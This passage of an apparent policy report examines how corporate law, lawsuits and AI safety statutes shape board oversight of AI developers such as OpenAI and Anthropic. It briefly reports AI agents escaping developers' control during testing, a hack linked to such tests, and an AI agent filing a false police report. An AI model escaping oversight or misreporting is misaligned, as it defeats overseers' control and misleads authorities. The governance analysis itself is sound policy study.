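Shareholders have to prove either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or ignored its warnings. The directors must have known that they were failing to do their job, so carelessness is not enough. Shareholders bring the case on the company's behalf, so they usually also have to show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue.

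*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had discussed them. The directors pointed out that Blue Bell was subject to food safety regulations and inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court said this did not amount to a system for the board to monitor food safety, which it considered "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

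Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that before the crashes no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the board did not regularly discuss it. They also said directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

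As in the ice cream case, the directors owed their duty to the company, so the loss that counted was Boeing's own, such as fines, compensation payments and cancelled orders. The judge acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the main victims. If an AI model badly hurt strangers but cost its developer almost nothing, the developer's shareholders would have little to recover from the directors.

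A Caremark claim is hard to prove when warnings never reached the board, because directors can't knowingly ignore a danger they weren't told about. OpenAI has a safety committee that receives briefings, so shareholders who sued over the July incident would probably have to show that specific warnings had reached the directors. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's may make it riskier for executives to stay silent. The Court of Chancery decided that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to their superiors or the board.

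New safety laws could widen what directors have to oversee. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the American mortgage market, because it saw this as a misjudged business risk. A court could see the release of a dangerous AI model the same way if no law forbids it. But once a statute requires a company to test its models or follow its published safety policy, the board needs a way to monitor compliance. A new law in California could add to the duties of directors of Delaware companies without any change to Delaware law. Dangers that the statute doesn't cover might still count as ordinary business risks.

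Outsiders still could not bring the claim. Even employees have very few ways to enforce directors' duties, according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines companies that adopt AI in several common law countries.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A public official can sue without owning shares or having suffered a loss. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company and the OpenAI Foundation. It names no directors but leaves room to add up to 100 unidentified defendants.

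The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it controlled and constantly supervised its experiments, but used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

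Part of the evidence for that claim is that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that warned of a danger cannot easily tell a court that nobody foresaw it. This is fair to the victims, but it could make other companies more reluctant to publish their worries or even write them down. Review before release works best when staff and directors say candidly what might go wrong, and fear of a lawsuit can discourage them from doing so.

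The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an official with subpoena power has had trouble learning what happened.

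OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the company's response as "extensive and transparent" and pointed to its technical reports, independent investigations and stronger safeguards. The company also said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks restitution and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two organisations, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. The order could matter more than the money, because a lawsuit over past conduct could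 lead a judge to require safeguards before future tests.

The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta also accused OpenAI on November 22 of having "put growth and speed ahead of safety". No ruling on the allegations had emerged by early December. The case could easily last for years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times before it ends.

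Other plaintiffs are trying related approaches. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, describes a suit against both the company and Sam Altman personally over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT to users, including children. A personal claim is harder for a chief executive to treat as a business expense, though Florida would have to connect Altman to the wrongdoing.

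In November, four non-profit groups also drew up a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order and lists incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to Philadelphia's police. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which could be difficult for groups whose main claim is that the companies endanger everyone.

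### Harms whose victims cannot sue

If a victim can't sue, *q* in Shavell's formula is zero. The company then expects to pay nothing, however rich it is and however much harm it does.

Some people never learn that an AI model harmed them. A job applicant may not know that a model rejected her application, let alone that it made a mistake. People not yet born can't sue over a decision a board makes today. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working court or solvent company left. Government lawsuits can help with some hidden harms, but officials have to discover them first.

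AI systems might eventually be victims too. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have morally important interests by around 2035. Such a system might be conscious or capable of sufficiently sophisticated planning and decision-making. They warned that mistakes in either direction could be serious, because people might neglect an AI system that can suffer or make sacrifices to protect one that can't.

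Companies may have to pay for accidents, but they may have no comparable financial reason to protect AI systems, as Long and colleagues pointed out. A model cannot hire a lawyer, and the company that might be harming it is also its owner. Public opinion could create some pressure, but people might sympathise with a system because it talks convincingly about its feelings, which is not good evidence that it has any.

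Long and colleagues used research ethics boards as a partial model. In the United States, separate committees review experiments on people and on animals before the experiments begin. Members often include scientists, ethicists and people from the local community. An animal committee asks whether an experiment is necessary and whether the researchers could replace the animals, use fewer of them or treat them less harshly. A committee applying the same approach to AI might ask whether a test that puts a model through 10,000 simulated threats could use 500.

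This approach has the advantage of not relying on the subject to complain. It also covers research, whereas a review just before release would come too late for a system that had suffered during training. But researchers often find ethics boards slow and burdensome, while ethicists accuse the animal committees of approving too much. Approving too much seems the more likely fault at an AI company that chooses its own committee, since protecting a model could mean changing how the company trains its main product.

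Long and colleagues recommended that companies begin by appointing an AI welfare officer, who would have access to information and make recommendations but could not set policy alone. This modest step would do little if the officer had no way to reach the board. AI welfare could also conflict with safety. Long and colleagues gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. This can help make a model safer for people, but it might be bad for a model with interests of its own. A committee responsible for both welfare and safety would at least have to address that trade-off openly.

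Whether the outside interests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors must weigh could ever include those of an AI system is an open question.

### The case against early review

The most obvious drawback of an early review is delay. If each month of waiting in the worked case reduced the profit from a released model by 10, the review's gain of 48.5 would disappear after a little over five months. Users would also lose out if a model that could help doctors or find security flaws arrived late. Waiting may achieve little if competitors do not wait.

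False alarms are another problem. The good review in the worked case stops 16 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so about three out of four models it blocks would have done no harm. These false alarms are worth accepting in that case because releasing a dangerous model harms society 99 times as much as blocking a safe one. But executives may see competitors release similar models without incident and conclude that the committee is too cautious. If they then press for weaker tests, an accurate review could gradually become a captured one.

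Reviewers can also miss harms they haven't thought to test for. A company that must pay for whatever harm it causes has more reason to look for unfamiliar dangers than a committee with a fixed list of tests, at least if courts will not excuse those dangers as unforeseeable. The tests themselves can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face hack showed, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while experimenting with its models. A board that cares about review before release therefore needs someone to check that the tests are safe before they start.

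A company may treat approval as an excuse. The US aviation regulator left much of the detailed checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, then certified the plane before either crash. Passengers and airlines had reason to trust that certificate. A weak approval can do more harm than none if it makes other people less careful.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that complying with safety standards set in advance should, in some situations, protect a company from later liability entirely. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of a wrong verdict can discourage firms from entering a market or developing something new, even when society would gain more from it than the firm would. Setting standards beforehand reduces that uncertainty. Full protection is reasonable where inspectors can reliably distinguish safe firms from dangerous ones,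 but tests of frontier models are not yet that reliable. Such protection would also weaken a company's reason to fix a danger it discovered after approval.

In Shavell's model, it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. If firms must meet a standard and also pay for any harm, the more dangerous firms have a reason to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which spares the safer firms some unnecessary expense. This benefit disappears when firms are so unlikely to be sued, or so unable to pay, that liability would not lead any of them to exceed the standard. That may well be true of an AI catastrophe, in which case the standard for catastrophic risks would have to be as strict as it would be without liability.

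## How far each legal system lets a company govern itself

A government that wants stricter safety checks can regulate what an AI company does to outsiders, but it may have little control over who supervises the company's executives. In the United States, the state where a company incorporates sets most of the rules for that supervision, and the company chooses the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, but Delaware law defines their directors' duties.

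### The internal affairs rule

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning relations among the company, its directors, officers and shareholders. The law of the places where the company operates governs its dealings with everyone else. California can therefore sue OpenAI over a hack, but it can't easily tell OpenAI how many independent directors to have or when shareholders may sue its directors. In *Opportunism and Internal Affairs*, Buccola (2018) defends this rule but finds that economic theories of the firm can't explain why the law divides a business this way.

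*Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, dates the rule to the 1860s. Most companies then operated only in the state that had chartered them, so the choice of law rarely mattered. Railways later spread business across state lines, but any state that tightened its rules risked losing companies that paid for charters. New Jersey sold charters to any company that wanted one until it passed stricter rules in 1913, and Delaware then became the main seller. By 2022 Delaware earned more than 28% of its net revenue from chartering companies, which gives its lawmakers a strong reason to keep managers happy.

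A 2005 dispute shows how much the choice of state can matter. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, wanted to stop a merger involving Examen, a Delaware company in which it owned 83% of the preferred shares. It relied on a California statute covering out-of-state companies that do most of their business in California and have most of their voting shares held there. The statute would have given preferred shareholders a separate vote, allowing VantagePoint to block the deal. Under Delaware law, all shareholders voted together, which left VantagePoint with about 13.5% of the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (Holland, 2005) that only Delaware law applied.

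Other states have tested the rule's limits. In 2018 California became the first state to require women on the boards of public companies headquartered there, wherever they were incorporated. *The Contested Edges of Internal Affairs* (Manesh, 2020) treated this as a challenge to the foundation of American company law. A Los Angeles court struck the law down in 2022 because it violated the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which left open whether California could regulate the boards of companies incorporated elsewhere.

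New York's highest court went further in 2024, in a case about FanDuel, a betting company headquartered in New York but incorporated in Scotland. The judges applied Scottish law, but said New York law could govern a company's internal affairs if New York's interest was dominant and the place of incorporation had only a minimal interest. FanDuel earned 10–15% of its revenue from New York customers, so the case was a poor test of that exception.

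The US Supreme Court has never made the internal affairs rule a constitutional requirement. *Dormancy and Delaware* argues that the court has also become more tolerant of state laws that affect business elsewhere, citing its 2023 decision to uphold California's rules on pork from other states. California might therefore be able to defend a law requiring every large AI developer in the state to have an independent safety committee. Congress could impose the same requirement with much less legal doubt, as it did with audit committees in 2002.

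### Delaware, Nevada and Texas

All three states have rewritten their company law since the start of 2025. The table compares the rules most relevant to supervising executives.

| | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When directors owe damages | For disloyalty or bad faith. A company's charter can excuse carelessness. | Only if a breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law | Much as in Nevada, for companies that are listed or opt in |
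| Controlling shareholders | Must be loyal, but owe no damages for carelessness | Must not pressure directors into breaching their duties | A court can confirm in advance that the directors reviewing a controller's deal are independent |
| Minimum stake to sue on the company's behalf | None | None | Up to 3%, if a listed company chooses to require it |
| Shareholders' access to records | Mainly minutes and other formal board papers | Almost none at listed companies | After six months or with a 5% stake, but generally not emails |

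Delaware's 2025 amendments, known as SB 21, mostly concern conflicts of interest. A controlling shareholder's deal with the company is now generally protected from challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of the other shareholders approves it. Previously, the deal needed both approvals to get the most lenient review in court. It still needs both if the controller is buying out the other shareholders, unless the deal is fair to them. Controllers also no longer owe damages for carelessness. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025) notes that this protection is automatic, whereas directors get theirs only if the charter provides it.

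Another change makes it harder to show that a director is too close to a controller. Under the Delaware Code, courts must now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's tests of independence. A shareholder can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Stock exchange tests usually miss friendships, so a controller's friend can still be presumed disinterested. Meta can rely on the presumption because it is a listed Delaware company, but OpenAI can't unless it lists its shares.

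A shareholder challenged SB 21 under the state constitution, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026 (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures*, 2026).

Most of SB 21 concerns deals between a company and its controller, so it normally has no direct bearing on safety decisions such as whether to release a dangerous AI model. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) also describes the law's new limits on shareholders' requests for records, which may matter more. In the ice cream case, the shareholders built their claim on what the board's minutes left out. They could probably still get those minutes today, but a warning that appeared only in executives' emails would be harder to obtain.

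Nevada gives directors more protection. To hold a director liable under the Nevada Revised Statutes (*NRS 78.138*), a shareholder must overcome a presumption in the director's favour, prove a breach of duty and prove that the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by University of Virginia law professor Michal Barzuza, describes a case in which two senior executives had drafted their own pay contracts and approved each other's. The court still found that the shareholder had not alleged enough. Shareholders of listed companies must also make detailed allegations without being able to inspect board minutes.

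In May 2025 Nevada extended similar protection to controlling shareholders. According to the law firm McDonald Carano, their only duty to the company and its other shareholders is not to use undue influence to make a director or officer breach a duty. Barzuza thinks this practically ends court review of deals in which controlling shareholders enrich themselves. Nevada's secretary of state has argued that the older protection for directors doesn't cover self-dealing, but Barzuza finds that neither the law's history nor the state's court decisions support this reading.

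The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) adopts a liability test like Nevada's. It also lets a listed company bar shareholders who own less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%, from suing on its behalf. Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, adopted the 3% minimum almost immediately. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was worth about $1.25 trillion when it bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. At that value, a 3% minimum would require a stake of $37.5 billion. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but few groups could reach that figure without a giant investment fund.

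Delaware, Nevada and Texas probably differ most when directors fail to monitor a danger. In Delaware, directors who consciously ignore their Caremark duty to monitor act in bad faith, and they can owe damages even if they broke no specific law. In Nevada or Texas, directors could argue that never discussing the danger was neglect, not "intentional misconduct". A judge might disagree, but shareholders would take a greater risk by suing.

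### Where the largest American AI companies are incorporated

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. Five of them are incorporated in Delaware. The entries for Google, Meta and Nvidia are based on their annual reports from early 2026.

| Company | Incorporated in | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors |
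| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Delaware | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half |
| Meta | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, has about 60% |
| Nvidia | Delaware | Nobody. Large investment funds are the biggest holders |
| OpenAI | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints directors, through a special class of stock |
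| SpaceX (including xAI) | Texas, since 2024 | Elon Musk has a large majority |

Delaware law lets companies distribute control in very different ways and doesn't require them to limit their founders' power. Zuckerberg can replace any Meta director who opposes him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns only a few percent of the shares and could lose a shareholder vote. The law also allowed OpenAI to give special powers to a charity and Anthropic to give them to a trust.

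A company can also drop a commitment it made voluntarily. Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a company with a stated public benefit, and by May 2024 it had given up that status.

### Whether companies move to the laxest state

Critics of American company law have long argued that companies move to wherever managers face the fewest constraints, and that states weaken their laws to attract them. Some lawmakers have openly said they want to attract companies. In 1987 a Nevada senator told colleagues that the state had to protect directors from liability to remain a leading place to incorporate. The sponsor of Texas's SB 29 called the bill a step toward making Texas "the corporate law capital of America" (Texas Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis*, 2025).

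Companies have responded, though slowly. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counted 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, or about one a month. Most went to Nevada or Texas. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reported that 17 companies had asked investors to approve a move from Delaware to Texas in the 2026 season of annual shareholder meetings, and that 11 had won approval by the time it was published. New listings shifted faster. Delaware's share of companies going public fell from over 80% in 2022–2024 to just under 62% in 2025, while Nevada had nearly 17% and Texas just under 4%, according to *DExit* (2026). One year of listings is a small sample, but the fall is large.

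The law firm Foley & Lardner found that most companies that proposed moving out of Delaware between January 2024 and March 2026 had a founder in charge or a controlling shareholder, and worked in technology, including AI. The companies' stated reasons included less legal exposure, more certainty and lower costs (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit*). A founder with most of the votes can choose the law under which other shareholders may sue him. Musk moved SpaceX to Texas in February 2024, weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, and Tesla followed in June. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, but neither company moved back.

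Companies look for predictable courts as well as lax rules when they choose where to incorporate. Nevada has offered directors broad protection since 1987, yet 67% of Fortune 500 companies are still incorporated in Delaware, where lawyers know the courts and can usually predict how they will rule. The drug developer TuHura Biosciences moved from Nevada to Delaware and told shareholders that Delaware's law was more comprehensive and that courts had interpreted it more fully (Glass Lewis, *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025*). Of ten companies that proposed a change of state as part of a merger or similar deal in late 2025, eight chose Delaware (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The State of US Reincorporations*).

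Companies also have reasons besides lower liability to incorporate outside Delaware. Foley & Lardner point to Delaware's franchise tax, an annual charge that can be high for large companies. Daily Journal's *The race for corporate America* quotes a Delaware lawyer who sees a few founder-led companies leaving but no "widespread exodus". Delaware lawyers have an obvious interest in saying so, but the counts of departures support the claim.

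A company that stays put can still benefit if its state loosens the rules to keep it, so counting departures misses part of the effect. Cooley describes SB 21 as Delaware's attempt to counter the idea that companies were leaving in a wave. Anthropic and Meta gained the law's protections without moving. Nevada extended its own protections two months after SB 21, which Barzuza regards as a response to Delaware. The theory is therefore wrong about most companies' behaviour but more convincing about lawmakers'.

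### What AI safety laws add

A state can still regulate the risk an AI company poses to outsiders, wherever the company is incorporated. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. OpenAI's newer safety policy is its framework under this law. Not For Private Gain notes that critics have accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety laws when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

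SB 53 requires a developer to describe the internal governance that will make its framework work, but the developer chooses that governance and does not need a safety committee or independent directors. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company of OpenAI's size.

The law does more to change what directors hear. Large developers must let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive that report. These employees therefore have a legal way to warn the board even if the chief executive would rather keep the warning quiet. The warning could still arrive three months late, and company staff run the process, but it could alert directors to a problem they would not have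 known to ask about.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act leaves the choice of directors to the company and its state of incorporation.

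The European Union comes closest to a rule about board structure. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter decide who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks. They can meet the oversight part by giving the job to a committee of the supervisory board, the equivalent part of a single board, or another suitable independent body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to fit this description.

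The code also calls for at least one senior executive to support and monitor risk management without running research or product development. This would stop a company from making the person in charge of a release the main check on that release's safety. But the code doesn't specify how a company must choose its committee's members, so a committee of the chief executive's friends could satisfy the wording if the company had formally given it responsibility.

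OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, but the AI Act binds all five companies when they offer general-purpose models in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million fine.

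### Germany, the United Kingdom and China

German law leaves large companies much less freedom to design their own boards, because a stock corporation's founding articles can depart from the statute only where the statute allows it. The corporation must have a management board, which runs the company, and a separate supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Nobody can sit on both. Sam Altman joined the safety committee of OpenAI's board in 2024 while he was chief executive, but he could not have joined such a committee on a German supervisory board.

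In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers, and half at those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, the chair, who normally represents shareholders, has a second vote to break ties. At an AI company, employee members could bring colleagues' worries to the board without going through the chief executive. They would not necessarily favour caution, because staff may want to protect their jobs or the value of their shares. The 750 OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 would have had a lot of power in board elections like these.

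German supervisory boards are formally independent of executives but still depend on their reports. Volkswagen had a supervisory board with employee members while it was cheating on emissions tests, and a supervisory board failed to stop the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books proved not to exist. A dominant family, a regional government or a trade union can also influence a German board in place of executives, and all three have done so at Volkswagen. These cases don't show that American boards would have done better, but they suggest that separating supervisors from executives is not enough on its own.

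The United Kingdom leaves more to the company. Executives and outside directors normally sit together on a single board. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, which usually means its shareholders. They must also consider employees, the community, the environment and the long term. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a scale of four models, from putting shareholders first to giving real weight to everyone affected. It places British law towards the shareholder end, because directors must consider others but owe their duty to the company. The paper describes the duty as flexible enough to cover AI but rarely enforced.

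Section 172 changes what directors should consider, but it does little to make them independent of executives because it doesn't affect who chooses them. It also allows a company to adopt a purpose other than its shareholders' benefit, which directors must then promote. A British AI company could make public safety its purpose if its shareholders agreed, though they could usually reverse the decision later with 75% of the votes.

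In China, the Communist Party also monitors companies. Its rules call for a Party branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to provide for the branch's activities. At state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. The Party's formal role in private companies is weaker, though executives have good reason to listen to it.

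The Chinese state can also buy a "golden share", a small stake that carries special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Another state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but the state gained influence over their Chinese businesses without having to change the law that governs the parents.

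A director backed by the Chinese state may be much freer to challenge a chief executive than one the chief executive helped choose. But this replaces executives' influence with that of the Party, which the public cannot vote out. Party officials might act quickly on an AI model that threatened social stability or helped criminals, but have little interest in restraining one that helped the state monitor its critics. There is little public evidence that golden shares have given officials detailed knowledge of AI safety tests.

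### DeepMind's attempt to gain autonomy from Google

A subsidiary's legal system may matter less than its parent's wishes. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never made its members public. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring, and a body made up mostly of Google executives was to review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

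DeepMind's directors owed their duties under British law. The OECD principles state that a director of a controlled company owes loyalty to that company and all its shareholders, not to the parent. This duty protects outside investors when a parent owns 60% of a company, but it offers little protection when the parent is the only shareholder. British law also lets a majority of shareholders remove any director, so Google could have replaced a DeepMind board that insisted on independence.

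DeepMind also depended on Google's money, and in 2019 its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Alphabet's directors, whose duties come from Delaware law, would have had to explain why they were giving up control of a business they had paid so much to build. They could perhaps have argued that it would help Alphabet's reputation or help the company keep researchers, but they had no duty to give up control.

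An earlier case shows how easily a parent company can remove a subsidiary's monitors. DeepMind had a panel of independent reviewers for its health work, including its use of British patients' data. In 2018 Google moved the health team into a new Google division, and the panel ended. Even if the reviewers were fully independent of DeepMind's managers, their role depended on how Google organised its business.

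DeepMind moved closer to Google in April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its Californian research group, to form Google DeepMind. The merged group now develops the Gemini models, which are central to Google's AI business. Internal councils review its most serious safety questions. They can bring expertise that Alphabet's directors lack, but they are part of the company whose models they assess.

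DeepMind's founders had most of their bargaining power before they sold the company. They could have refused to sell unless Google put some of DeepMind's voting shares in an independent trust, though Google might then have paid less or decided not to buy. Anthropic created its trust while its founders still controlled the company, and investors who bought shares afterwards had to accept it. When DeepMind's leaders sought a similar separation after the sale, they needed their owner's permission to limit its power.

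## OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some control of the company to people whom its executives and investors can't easily dismiss, which DeepMind's leaders were unable to do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block the release of a particular model. Anthropic's trustees can't block a release themselves, but they choose most of the directors, who could block one.

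### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI, by Not For Private Gain's count, in return for accepting its October 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out parallel commitments the next day. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and OpenAI's charity exists to benefit all of humanity.

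The OpenAI Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds its special class of shares. Its power to remove directors is not exclusive, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025, but it would still choose the replacement for any director someone else removed. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, which include changing its mission, selling material assets and creating new shares that can vote for directors, but not releasing a model.

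The committee oversees releases instead. It belongs to the Foundation, and under the memorandum a contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is valuable because the company writes those thresholds, and a committee that could only enforce them could not act when a threshold was too lenient or a danger had no threshold. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not added this power to its Preparedness Framework, so an employee who read only that document might think that satisfying the thresholds was enough for release.

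On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, but the company has not said publicly which questions those are. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it could examine tests of models that OpenAI never intends to sell, like those involved in the Hugging Face incident. But the memorandum mentions a power to halt only for releases. Whether the committee could also stop a test or a training run probably depends on the wording of the contract, which OpenAI promised to give to California but has not published.

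The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, so at least one member has no duty to investors. The chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they get. This stops executives from telling the directors more than they tell him, but not from telling both too little. If the chief executive doesn't pass on a warning, neither Kolter nor the directors receive it.

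Another term of the memorandum could help with that. The company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could use this term to borrow OpenAI researchers and have them examine raw test results, though the researchers would later return to working for the executives whose decisions they had questioned.

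### How firmly the agreements bind OpenAI

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a serious weakening of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Material changes to the committee's authority also require advance notice, but no minimum period applies.

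Notice is weaker than a veto because an attorney general who disliked a proposal would still have to negotiate or go to court in San Francisco. But OpenAI can't abandon the memorandum on its own, as it could a voluntary safety policy, because ending it requires the written consent of both sides.

California might consent. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the Ben & Jerry's comparison, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The Foundation could also give up its special shares. The Foundation's board would make that decision, and most of its members also sit on the company's board.

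### The committee's record

Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he said, the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed models. These informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because executives who expect such requests have a reason to do the work earlier.

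Little else about the delays is public, not even when or why the committee asked for them. A two-day wait for a missing document and a two-month wait for better safeguards would both count as delays. Kolter met no resistance, perhaps because executives respect the committee, or perhaps because it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed each of the 20 concessions. It judged that OpenAI was keeping five, including the committee's power to demand safeguards. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign to the contrary. The remaining seven were unclear, not yet due, or at risk of being breached. These are critics' judgments, but the eight presumptions suggest how little an outsider can check.

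The committee's part-time members still had no visible staff in September, and the Foundation lacked a chief executive. OpenAI may have lent staff to the committee without announcing it. If it hasn't, the directors bear some of the responsibility, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board insist that it do so.

Paul Christiano's arrival that month brought the committee more expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. On joining, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that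 risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views seems unlikely to approve a model as a formality. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, a standard the committee cannot yet meet because its decisions are private.

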